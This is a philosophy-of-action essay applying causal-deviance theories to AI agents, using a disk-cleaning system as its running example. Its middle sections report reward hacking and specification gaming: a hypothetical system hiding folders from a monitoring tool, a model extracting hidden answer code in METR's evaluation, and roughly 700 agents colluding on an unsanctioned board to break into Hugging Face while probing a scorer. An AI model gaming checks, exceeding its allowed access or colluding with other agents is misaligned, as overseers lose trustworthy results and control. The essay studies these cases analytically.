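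Interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal states represent and do, might still provide what Goldman expected from neurophysiology. Researchers can intervene on single states in a network, which they can't do with a climber's brain. They could compare many runs in which the goal of freeing space led to a deletion. In some runs the goal might affect the command through a comparison of the folders, and in others by disrupting unrelated parts of the network. If the runs fell into clearly separate groups, basic deviance in networks might be a single physical type, as it is in the agents Mele imagines.

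But to call one of the groups deviant, researchers would have to judge which deletions the system had performed intentionally, so Keil's objection would still apply. Yashin likewise argues that neurophysiologists alone will not be enough. We can rely partly on what people sincerely tell us about their actions, but language models' reports of their own states are much less reliable. Studying the network would also miss other kinds of deviance. The clean-up that follows a rejected command happens outside the network, and confusing two folders is a mistake only in relation to what is on the disk.

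### What deviant chains deviate from

According to Keil, deviant chains do not depart from the laws of nature, and it is not quite right to say they depart from the agent's plan either, because plans are much less detailed than the world. Every action turns out slightly differently from what the agent expected, usually harmlessly. Keil compares a plan with a novel. If Flaubert does not tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about whether she has one. Similarly, the gunman had not noticed the pigs, so the stampede did not contradict his plan.

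Keil's own answer is that the agent can fill in the gap afterwards. Once the gunman knows what happened, he can truthfully say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." The chain deviates from the course of events that would have matched his intention as he now specifies it. Specifying the intention makes it more precise without changing it, since he cannot sincerely deny that he meant to kill. Keil adds that a deviant chain may go undetected, perhaps for years, if for example the bullet reached its victim only by ricocheting off a rock.

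An agent might say anything in retrospect, so Keil adopts Lumer's test of whether the agent would have proceeded in the same way had he known of the complication in advance. The footballer would still have kicked the ball, so he scored intentionally. Keil thinks the agent's state of mind at the time already fixed the answer, even though nobody asked. He does not think this rescues the causal theory, because that theory can appeal only to attitudes that caused the action, and the gunman formed his judgment about the pigs afterwards.

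Lumer's test gives doubtful results when the agent does not care how the goal comes about. A ruthless gunman who learned that his shot would miss but start a deadly stampede might still fire. The test then implies that he kills his victim intentionally even when he knows nothing about the stampede. Keil could reply that a gunman who knew about the stampede would have a different plan, one that included it. But a footballer who knew about the deflection could include it in his plan too, and the test would no longer distinguish the two cases.

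Keil denies that anyone intends to reach a goal by any possible route, because allowing such intentions would blur the difference between what we do and what happens to us. A system whose only instruction is to free up space might come close to having such an intention. It might write the delete command even if the text stated that the command would fail and set off the clean-up.

Researchers can test Lumer's question on a model, whereas for a person it usually remains hypothetical. They can return to the text just before the command, add a sentence about the clean-up, and run the model many times to see how often it still writes the command. This test does not rely on the model's later account of what it meant to do. However, rewording a prompt can change a model's behavior even when the meaning stays the same. If the model writes the command with one wording and stops with another, its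 state before the command may not have fixed any answer to Lumer's question. On Keil's account, the chain would then have nothing definite to deviate from.

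## Specification gaming and whose intention is missed

An AI system's behavior can depart from its designers' plans as well as from any plan of its own. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the stated measure of success in a way its designers did not want. Suppose developers train the disk-space system by rewarding it whenever a monitoring tool reports more free space. The system starts moving large folders into a hidden area of the disk that the tool does not count. The reported free space rises, but the disk is as full as before.

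Researchers also call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed, like the monitoring tool's figure. In the second, the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a gap, such as a game that accepts illegal moves. Developers have to change the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second.

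Some of the earlier evidence comes from games. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported specification gaming by reasoning models with access to a chess game's code. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), accepts the finding but is cautious about how far it applies to other settings.

### Two causal chains

Specification gaming resembles the case of the gunman whose stray shot stampedes the wild pigs. Somebody had a plan, and a result that fits it came about by a route the plan did not include. But the gunman made the plan and also fired the shot. In specification gaming, the plan belongs to the designers and the behavior to the system, so there are two causal chains:

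```
Designers' chain:   designers' intention → training → system's behavior
System's chain:     system's reason-state → output → result
```

Designer-level deviance occurs when the designers' intention leads, through training, to behavior that meets their measure in a way they did not plan. Agent-level deviance occurs when a reason-state of the system leads to a result that fits that state, but the system does not bring the result about intentionally. The hidden folders are an example of designer-level deviance. If the system has the goal of a high figure and represents hiding folders as a way to get one, its own causal chain may be as ordinary as that of the man who flips a switch to turn on the light.

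Even at the designer level, the comparison with the wild pigs is only partly right. The gunman's victim died, whereas the developers gained no free space, only the high figure they wanted as a sign of it. Their intention to raise the figure was fulfilled through a deviant chain, but their plan to free up space failed.

Either chain can be deviant without the other, which gives four combinations:

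| Designers' chain | System's chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | Ordinary | The system identifies a leftover folder and deletes it to free space |
| Deviant | Ordinary | The system works out that the tool ignores the hidden area and moves folders there to raise the figure |
| As planned | Deviant | The goal of freeing space disrupts the network, and the garbled output happens to be a command to delete a leftover folder |
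| Deviant | Deviant | The system tries to delete a folder, but a slip in the command moves it to the hidden area, and the figure rises |

The garbled command counts as going to plan only because developers rarely plan what happens inside a network. They reward the system for deleting leftovers and let training determine the rest. If they had also intended the system to choose a folder by comparing several, both chains would be deviant.

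Both chains could also be deviant in the games that *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses to measure reward hacking. Roth and colleagues planted bugs in the games and wrote software to detect when a model exploits one. For example, their version of the word game Wordle accepts guesses that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. A model that finds this bug in the code and submits a short word to exploit it wins intentionally. A weaker model might miscount the letters in its guess and win by accident. Roth and colleagues concede that this kind of accident can happen, and their software would record a hack either way.

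Some definitions of intent cover only the designers' causal chain. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. By this standard, hiding the folders was unintentional because nobody built the system to do that. But the system itself may still have hidden them on purpose.

### Three scores for the same runs

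An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can depend on whether evaluators apply the stated measure or the intention behind it. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

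The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model's behavior is the same in every row. METR's standard method, counting the attempts as failures, measures the model's performance against what the evaluators intended, while counting them as successes compares it only with the measure they used. Neither choice depends on whether the model extracted the code in order to get the answer, which is what matters for the model's own causal chain.

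METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Some apparent gaming may therefore come from unclear instructions. The behavior could still be intentional, just as a waiter who misunderstands an order still means to bring the dish he brings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them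 joined the attack.

Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and was told that any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the scorer, the software that marks the results. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues judge that its main motive was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

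To study motives, the investigators had AI systems analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The systems classified 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other attempts. They classified understanding the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 percent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

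The agents already had answers that the real scorer would have accepted, but they kept working because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained those answers. Their behavior therefore makes more sense given what they believed about the scorer than given how it actually worked. This fits Davidson's account, in which the belief that forms part of a primary reason can be false.

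Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely changed what they did. Unlike the gunman, who did not foresee the pigs, these agents apparently recognized that they were departing from what their designers wanted. Someone can follow their own plan while knowingly departing from another person's.

### Whether gaming shows that a system is not an agent

A sceptic might argue that a system that games its score is not an agent. On this view, anyone asked to free up disk space would understand what the administrator wanted, whereas a system that hides folders does not understand the task and only repeats what training happened to reward.

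This argument fails if the system's behavior is flexible and directed at the measured goal. A student who steals the answers to an exam defeats the exam's purpose, but she steals them intentionally and may plan the theft carefully. Similarly, a system might try another trick when one fails, and stop cheating when cheating would lower its score. It would then be pursuing a goal, though not the one its designers wanted.

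The argument is more convincing if the behavior is a reflex left by training. Suppose hiding folders raised the score so often that the system now hides every large folder it finds, even after the administrator has installed a tool that counts the hidden area. The rewards explain this tendency, but the command is not caused by a goal of getting a high figure.

A system could also pursue a goal without reflecting on its reasons. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes actions that are intelligent ways of fulfilling a purpose even though the agent need not be aware of having reasons. Nature is responsible for the apparent concern with rationality, not the agent. Training might play the same role for an AI system. So even if a system does not think about its reasons as reasons, its gaming may not be a mere reflex.

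People seem to see an AI system as a cause of what it does even when a developer also contributed. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 participants about a user who asks an AI system to generate money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the system's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. When the researchers added a developer to the story, people gave the developer a large causal role and the user a smaller one, but did not reduce the system's. However, participants were told that the system had chosen the means itself, so these results don't show whether real systems make such choices.

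### Distinguishing a goal from a reflex

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues consider adaptation the most important feature of goal-directed behavior. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If his grass needed less water, he would water it less. Researchers can test a system for adaptation by changing how its actions lead to outcomes and checking whether its behavior changes.

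MacDermott and colleagues point out that adaptation can happen at different speeds. A person can respond to cold weather by putting on a coat, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. A gaming reflex is like the fur, because the adaptation happened during training. To detect a goal in the system itself, researchers have to change the situation after training, for instance by saying in the prompt that the tool now counts the hidden area. It suggests a reflex if the system still moves folders there, but if it stops, or looks for another place that the tool ignores, it is probably pursuing a high figure.

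*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a related test. Suppose an agent's action *a* causes an outcome *o*. The agent intended *o* if another action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent had *a′* also been guaranteed to cause *o*. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Researchers could apply this test to the disk-space system by guaranteeing it a high figure for deleting only leftovers and seeing whether it still hides folders.

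The test assumes that the behavior was a decision. Ward and colleagues discuss the nephew who loses control of his car and kills his uncle, and conclude that the killing was unintended because he did not know who the pedestrian was. But if he had recognized his uncle, whom he wanted dead, and then swerved into him out of nerves, he still would not have killed him intentionally. Researchers therefore also need evidence that the system's goal guided its output.

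Existing experiments offer partial evidence. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three games and found that most of the five models they tested hacked more often as the games became harder. Under Ward's test, we would expect roughly this from a model that wants to win, because honest play is more likely to succeed in an easy game. Longer games might also give a model more chances to find a hack, but this would not explain the Wordle results, because the researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses.

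They also argue that hacking is deliberate because a model that has hacked once almost always hacks again. Repetition is evidence that the hacking isn't accidental, but a reflex would repeat too. The earlier hack also remains in the text that the model processes, so the model may be continuing a pattern.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, argued that if gaming is instinctive, more reasoning might lead a model to reconsider, whereas if it is purposeful, more reasoning might increase it. The six models compared, all from 2025, gamed more overall at high reasoning effort than at low. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less in at least one setting when it reasoned more. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, which suggests that some of their gaming did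 not depend on working out a plan.

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, also raised the rate of gaming. In four pairs of models, the version with this training gamed 32 to 170 percent more often than the other. The average increase was 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in other tasks. Instructions not to game nearly eliminated it in a sales task but had less effect in coding tasks, so gaming in code may be closer to a trained habit. However, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

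The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed signs of both. One prepared to tamper with the scoring, estimated that this was more likely to ruin its result than improve it, and removed what it had set up. A reflex would not normally respond to such an estimate. But others joined the group's work with little thought about whether it would help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to gather information for the rest. They may have had the goal of helping other agents, or training may have left them with a habit of cooperating. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose.

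Researchers could get better evidence by experimenting on a model's internal states. They could look for a pattern of activations that represents the expected score and suppress it, while leaving the large folders and the monitoring tool in the prompt. If the model still hides the folders, those cues alone may be enough to trigger the behavior. If it stops hiding them but can still carry out other commands, the expected score probably helped cause the gaming.

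## Plans, proximal intentions and guidance

Evidence that a goal helped cause a command does not rule out deviant cases such as the garbled delete command. Philosophers have tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions to the causal theory. These conditions concern the agent's plan, the last mental state before the movement, or what happens during the movement.

### How closely the result must follow the plan

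In 1968, Jerome Shaffer proposed that someone who needs a means to reach an end brings about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. In Chisholm's example, a nephew who wants his uncle dead runs over a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. On Shaffer's proposal, the nephew did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not run over the pedestrian intentionally. Keil objects that taking the right steps is not always enough, since the agent also relies on later events going as expected.

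Alfred Mele and Paul Moser compare the whole course of events with what the agent had reason to expect. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes their definition from 1994. In simplified form, a person does something intentionally if and only if:

1. Doing it is an action.
2. She suitably follows a plan contained in her intention, so that the plan guides her.
3. What happens does not diverge significantly from the process her evidence indicated, or she is exercising a suitably reliable skill.
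4. Her method is a suitably reliable way to succeed, and this depends on her having suitably reliable control over whether she succeeds.

The gunman in the wild pigs case fails conditions 3 and 4, and so does the disk-space system when its rejected command triggers a clean-up that deletes the folder. Plan-matching therefore rules out many cases of consequential deviance.

However, every course of events departs a little from the plan, and the definition does not specify how much is allowed. The word "suitably" occurs five times in the original. Relating the limit to the agent's evidence helps, because a footballer knows that goalkeepers sometimes touch the ball, whereas the gunman had no reason to expect pigs. But this still leaves open how big a surprise must be to count as significant.

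Di Nucci argues that trying to avoid the question by making the plan more detailed changes the example instead of explaining it. The case was puzzling because the gunman got what he intended. If he intended to kill his victim specifically by hitting her in the chest, the stampede did not fulfil his intention. Keil agrees that such a case is a failure and not a deviant chain.

Di Nucci adds that another deviant chain can fit the new plan. Suppose the bullet hits the victim in the chest, a bullet-proof vest stops it, and the impact knocks her onto a knife that kills her. The plan would have to exclude this chain too, and then others, until it contained more detail than anyone has in mind. People also often care about the end and hardly about the means.

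Even a perfect match between the plan and what happens is not enough. In another of Di Nucci's examples, Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes hold of it halfway and guides it to her. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not. In an AI counterpart, a system sends a correct delete command, a network fault scrambles it on its way to the disk, and a technician notices and retypes it. The folder disappears just as the system planned, but only because of the technician.

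If researchers compare an AI agent's written plan with the record of what happened, the verdict will depend on how much the agent happened to write. The clean-up matches a plan that reads "free up 40 gigabytes" but not one that also names the command, even if the agents that wrote the two plans would otherwise have behaved identically.

Plan-matching also helps little with basic deviance. People rarely have a plan for how to open their own hands, so the climber has no such plan that events could depart from.

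### An intention to act now

Mele proposed a different condition in 1992, that the immediate cause of an intentional action must be the agent's forming an intention to do it. Myles Brand similarly allowed no gap between the mental cause and the start of the bodily process. In Davidson's original story, the climber never forms an intention to let go, so letting go does not count as intentional under Mele's condition.

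The condition has more trouble with the other version of the story, in which the climber forms a proximal intention to let go and only then loses control of his hands. Brand could answer that the nervousness still comes between the intention and the movement. But in ordinary actions, other things come between them too, such as nerve signals. Keil points out that Brand would have to say exactly what must not happen between the two. John Bishop doubted that the idea of an immediate cause makes sense, any more than the idea of two points on a line with no other point between them.

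In a later discussion, Mele considered several places where the climber's nerves could interfere. The intention might send no signals to his muscles, or the signals might fail to reach them. In the hardest version, the signals arrive and his fingers begin to open, but feeling them move unnerves him and his grip gives way. Because the intention started the movement in the normal way and the nervousness took over afterwards, no condition on how a movement starts can exclude cases like this.

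Some philosophers try to solve the problem of causal deviance with finer-grained states. Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes distal, proximal and motor intentions. A distal intention might be to attend a conference. Proximal intentions fit the plan to the present situation, and motor intentions represent the movement itself and monitor it from moment to moment. Chen's *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (2025) offers a counterexample. John intends to go down on one knee to propose, but stress gives him cramps that bring him to his knee. The movement is so smooth that it matches his motor representation exactly, and he notices nothing unusual.

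Chen takes the case as a reason to look beyond the causal theory. The case shows at least that a match between representation and movement is not enough, at the level of muscles as well as plans. But it leaves open what would have happened if John had changed his mind halfway down. If the cramps would have forced him to the ground anyway, he was not controlling the movement.

Language models raise a further difficulty for the proximal condition. The states immediately before a token are in the network's last layers, which set the scores for possible next tokens. A state there that raises the score of "delete" is close enough to the output to be its immediate cause, but it does not look much like an intention. Earlier states are better candidates. Claude's features for a planned rhyme, for example, were active at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. Requiring an intention to be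 the immediate cause of the output would exclude the states that most resemble intentions.

### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it occurs. Causal theorists instead try to distinguish actions from mere movements by their earlier causes. Frankfurt objected that almost any sequence of such causes could end in a movement that the person does not control.

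Frankfurt began with purposive behavior, whose course can adjust to compensate for interference through a mechanism independent of whatever caused the interference. Not all purposive behavior is action. Carafa gives Frankfurt's example of a pupil that widens as the light fades. The widening is purposive, but a mechanism in the eye, not the person, guides it.

An agent can guide a movement without making any adjustments. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver never touches the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. The car's movement is still under his guidance because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so. Di Nucci adds that guidance has to be passive in this way, because if guiding were itself an action, we would be explaining action in terms of another action.

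The condition gives the right result for the climber, even when he has a proximal intention. If the rope had stuck to his glove, his hand would not have moved to free it, and if he had changed his mind, his fingers would have kept slipping. Suppose instead that he feels his grip loosening, could easily tighten it, and lets the rope run. Then he plausibly drops his partner intentionally, although nervousness started the movement. This supports Frankfurt's claim that how a movement begins does not settle whether it is an action.

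Guidance explains consequential deviance less well. A marksman who hits his target does so intentionally, even though he cannot correct the bullet in flight. John Searle required an intention to remain effective at every stage of an action, and Keil objects that the bullet flies too fast for that. Di Nucci argues that lack of control also explains the wild pigs case, because the gunman cannot control the pigs. This must be control in a wider sense than Frankfurt's, since the marksman cannot intervene in the bullet's path either. The marksman differs from the gunman in having a reliable method, which is closer to Mele and Moser's fourth condition than to guidance.

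### Guidance with or without causes

Many causal theorists have accepted guidance and made it part of what "the right way" means. Kieran Setiya holds that when someone performs a basic action intentionally, the desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object." Mele also uses guidance to explain why the unnerved climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner. Bishop requires any causal theory that mentions control to explain it in other terms, because otherwise the theory would explain action using a notion that already contains action.

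Mele thinks that even the coasting driver fits the causal theory. The driver could not be satisfied with the car's course unless he had some desire or intention about it, and it is natural to say that he coasts because he wants to. Di Nucci answers that Mele has shown only that the driver might intend to coast. The driver might just intend to get home, have nothing against coasting, and so leave the controls alone.

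Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. Sartorio argues that when a bystander fails to jump into the water to save a drowning child, he fails because he does not form an intention to jump in, whether or not he also forms an intention to stay out. If the driver's coasting is likewise a failure to brake, it is explained by his lack of an intention to brake, and the lack of an intention is not a mental state that could be the cause.

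Di Nucci therefore drops the requirement that states with a fitting content cause the action. He does not deny that actions have causes, or that intentions exist and may sometimes be among those causes. But in his reply to Mele, the driver still has an aim. A driver who did not care where the car went would have no reason to correct its course, however skilled he was. Guidance seems to require a goal, even if that goal causes the movement only if something goes wrong. AI researchers who adopt Frankfurt's account therefore still have to look for the goal.

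His account also makes it hard to tell whose guidance it is. Causal theorists can say that the driver guides the car, and not the pupil of his eye, because his intentions control only the car. Di Nucci needs another way to make this distinction. He considers a version of the superhero case in which Ian's aim is good and the superhero merely watches, ready to intervene. He suggests that both might then have guidance and both might kill Jen intentionally. By the same reasoning, an administrator who watches an AI system's commands, ready to stop it, would be deleting every folder that the system deletes, though it seems more natural to say that she allows the deletions.

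### A feedback controller for disk space

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course, offers a way to explain guidance without mentioning agents. A feedback controller has a goal, a measurement of the present state, an error, which is the difference between the two, and a rule that turns the error into a correction:

error(t) = goal − measured state(t)

correction(t) = f(error(t))

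A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 has an error of 3 and turns on the heat. When the error reaches zero, it turns the heat off.

Suppose the administrator wants 50 gigabytes free, and the disk has 10. The disk-space system proceeds as follows:

| Measured state | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB free | 40 GB | Write a command to delete "old_exports" |
| 10 GB free, with the message "permission denied" | 40 GB | Ask the administrator for permission |
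| 10 GB free, permission granted | 40 GB | Write the command again |
| 50 GB free | 0 GB | Stop |

The failed command shows that a controller needs more information than the size of the error. The error is 40 gigabytes in each of the first three rows, so a controller that responded only to this number would keep sending the same command. The system also has to use the message to work out why the command failed. This fits a principle from control theory, mentioned in *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), that an effective regulator needs a model of the process it regulates.

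Suppose logging the error message triggers the automatic clean-up, as before, and the clean-up deletes the folder. The measured state is 50 gigabytes and the error is zero, so the controller registers success and the system stops, although its command did not bring about the result in the planned way. Feedback about a result therefore does not exclude consequential deviance. To exclude it, the system would have to check how the space became free, which again means comparing what happened with its plan.

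A thermostat also meets the definition, and few people think that thermostats act. Chai and Railton accept that agency comes in degrees. They are willing to call a sponge larva a limited agent because it swims toward light and avoids threats, although it cannot plan. In their view, a system solves a problem itself, rather than through chance or outside manipulation, partly because it keeps adjusting to gaps between expected and actual outcomes. A causal theorist would also require the goal to be a reason-state that produces the corrections because of what it represents.

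### Feedback within a pass, between tokens and between tool calls

Whether a language model guides its output depends on whether we consider one pass through the network or several. Within one pass, computation runs from the first layer to the last. A later layer may compensate for a disturbance in an earlier one, but it cannot compare the token with what the model was aiming at, because the token does not exist yet. A snap of the fingers is similarly over too quickly for the person to correct it, and we still count it as an action. The lack of feedback within one pass therefore need not rule out action, but any guidance of a longer command must come from later passes.

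There is a feedback loop between tokens, since each pass takes in the tokens that earlier passes produced. Suppose the system is writing the name "old_exports" when the software draws an unlikely token that begins "old_reports" instead. In the usual design, the model cannot erase what it has written, but it could leave the command incomplete so that the software rejects it, or write that it has made a mistake and start again. Once the software has run the completed command, it is too late for the model to correct the mistake in these ways, as it is too late for the marksman to correct his aim after he fires.

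A system can receive its own output as input without correcting its errors. A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, for example, produces a howl. Similarly, the models in Shkolnikov's experiment on secret choices stuck to whichever option they had happened to name first. That consistency is useful if the first answer was right, but if a model sampled the wrong folder by chance in the middle of a command, the same tendency would make it continue with that folder.

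Models usually disowned the unrelated words that Lindsey put into their replies, which is some evidence that they can detect output that does not fit. But they did so in response to a question, so the experiment does not show that they would have corrected the mistake unprompted. A direct test of guidance would replace one token in a half-written command and measure how often the model recovers. Researchers could do the same with a planned rhyme by changing a word in the middle of the line. A model that still reached "rabbit" by a different route would be compensating for interference, as Frankfurt's definition requires.

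Tool calls provide the clearest feedback, because the results come from outside the model. Chai and Railton describe a user asking an agent to buy a cinema ticket. The agent checks showtimes and reviews, considers the user's preferences and then buys the ticket. A tool result showing that the first cinema is sold out can prompt the agent to try another.

The coasting driver is harder to reproduce at this scale. Suppose the system starts an hour-long backup. The model typically computes nothing during that hour, because the software runs the network again only when there is a result to process. If the software reports progress every minute and lets the model cancel, the model is in a position to intervene, even if it never needs to. If the software reports only when the backup has finished, the model cannot affect the backup while it runs. Whether the system guides its own tool call can therefore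 depend on a setting in the surrounding software.

Long tasks provide indirect evidence of correction. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, and one uncorrected error ruins the whole:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If the system notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.1 percent per step:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

METR's standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours of human work. That figure is not robust, and it doesn't measure the number of steps in a task, but a system that never repaired its mistakes would still need an extremely low error rate to finish work of that length.

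A more specific example is the agent in the Hugging Face attack that considered tampering with its scoring and then decided against it. It adjusted its behavior to an expected outcome before that outcome occurred, which a thermostat cannot do. Chai and Railton nevertheless consider it an open question how far larger models alone will lead to reliable planning over long tasks, and they note that uncertainties compound when a task has many steps.

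### One lasting intention or a new state at each step

In Setiya's version of the theory, the desire that causes an action also continues to guide it. A person who stops writing a letter to cook a snack is still writing the letter, in a broad sense, because her intention to finish it organizes what she does. Language models less obviously have anything that lasts in this way. The network computes new activations for every token, so it might form a new goal-state each time from the text so far.

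The comparison with the clerks leaves out the stored activations from earlier tokens, which later passes use. A pattern that the network computed while processing the administrator's request could influence every token of every later command. The request also stays in the text, at least until the text grows so long that the software replaces its older parts with a summary. The guiding state might thus be one stored pattern that the network uses repeatedly, or a series of new patterns that it computes from the same words.

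This difference may not matter much for guidance alone. Relief drivers can keep a coach on its route all night if each knows the destination and corrects the steering. The causal theory requires that the goal at each step have the same content as before, that this not be a coincidence, and that the corrections depend on the goal. People may not meet a stricter standard either. The letter-writer probably does not think about her letter while she is frying an egg, and something has to remind her of it afterwards.

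Whether the network stores a goal or reconstructs it at every step matters especially for the kind of intention that Bratman described, which resists reconsideration. If the network reconstructs the goal, any text added since the last step can change it. For example, if a tool returns a long error message about permissions, the next state might represent the goal of fixing permissions and no longer the goal of freeing space. Each correction would then be sensible in itself, but the steps would no longer serve one goal. A single stored pattern would give the system something constant to return to, although later passes might ignore it.

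Researchers could test which description is more accurate by changing the stored activations partway through a task. They could replace the pattern for freeing space, wherever the network had stored it, with one for organizing files, and leave the text unchanged. If the system started organizing files and kept doing so, the stored pattern was guiding it. If it soon went back to freeing space, it was inferring its goal again from the administrator's words.

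## Sensitivity to the content of reasons

Replacing one goal with another, and checking whether the behavior changes to match, tests both for guidance and for a condition that Christopher Peacocke proposed in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). Peacocke required a reason to "differentially explain" the action, which means that what the agent does must be a function of what the agent intends. For example, someone who intends to raise her hand ten centimetres raises it about ten, and if she had intended twenty, she would have raised it about twenty.

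The climber fails this condition. His grip depends on whether he wishes to be rid of his partner, but not on the details of that wish. If he had meant to let the rope out slowly, or to let go with only his left hand, the same attack of nerves would have opened both hands in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, different mental states in a deviant chain would not have led to corresponding differences in the action.

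### How much an act depends on a goal

Sensitivity comes in degrees, and an invented example shows how to measure it. Suppose an agent may have the goal of deleting any one of three folders, and each goal is equally likely. Whichever goal it has, it deletes the right folder with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05:

| Goal | Deletes "old_exports" | Deletes "logs" | Deletes "cache" |
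|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "old_exports" | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Delete "logs" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Delete "cache" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Information theory measures the dependence by how much knowing the goal reduces our uncertainty about the output. Before we know the goal, the three outputs are equally likely, and the uncertainty H(output) is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Once we know the goal, some uncertainty remains:

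H(output | goal) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.569 bits

shared information = 1.585 − 0.569 ≈ 1.02 bits

The goal and the output therefore share about 1.02 bits of information out of a possible 1.58. If every goal led the agent to delete "old_exports", they would share none, and the agent would be like the climber, whose hands open the same way whatever the details of his aim.

A high figure is not enough, however, because the act has to fit the goal as well as depend on it. If an agent always deleted the folder listed after the one it was aiming at, its goal and its act would share all 1.58 bits, but it would never do what it intended.

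The example also helps with an obvious worry about language models, which is that the software often picks tokens at random. Suppose the probabilities in the table come from the model's scores for the token that begins the folder's name, at a temperature of 1. Keeping the scores fixed and changing only the temperature gives these results:

| Temperature | Chance of the right folder | Shared information |
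|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 1.52 bits |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.02 bits |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 bits |

Random selection weakens the system's sensitivity to the content of its goal without eliminating it. At every temperature in the table, the folder specified by the goal is the most likely to be deleted. Similarly, a basketball player who makes nine out of ten free throws scores intentionally when the ball goes in, even though she cannot be sure of making the shot. When the software selects the wrong folder, the system has failed rather than succeeded through a deviant chain.

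A lucky draw can still produce something close to deviance. Suppose training has left the model with a strong habit of deleting "old_exports", and the chance of drawing "logs" is 5 percent whatever the goal is. If the system's goal is to delete "logs" and the software happens to draw that name, the result matches the goal only by coincidence, because the goal did not make it more likely. If the goal had raised the chance from 5 to 10 percent, it would have made some difference, but the success would still depend more on luck than most people would accept in an intentional action.

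### Outcomes that were coming anyway

Instead of changing the goal, researchers can leave it alone and change whether there is still any need to pursue it. This is the idea behind the definition of intention by Ward and colleagues, which the discussion of specification gaming introduced. An agent intended to cause an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other choice would have been at least as good for the agent. In slightly simplified symbols:

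E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with o fixed]

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do, and π′ is another policy it could have followed. U is utility, which measures how good the result is from the agent's point of view, and E denotes expected value. On the right-hand side, the outcome o keeps the value it would have had under π.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system assigns a value of 10 to freeing disk space and −1 to the risk of deleting a folder. Deleting "old_exports" is then worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the space were going to become free anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the system would leave the folder alone, so it intended to free the space. If the colleague's data were going to be lost anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the system would still delete the folder, so it did not intend to destroy the data.

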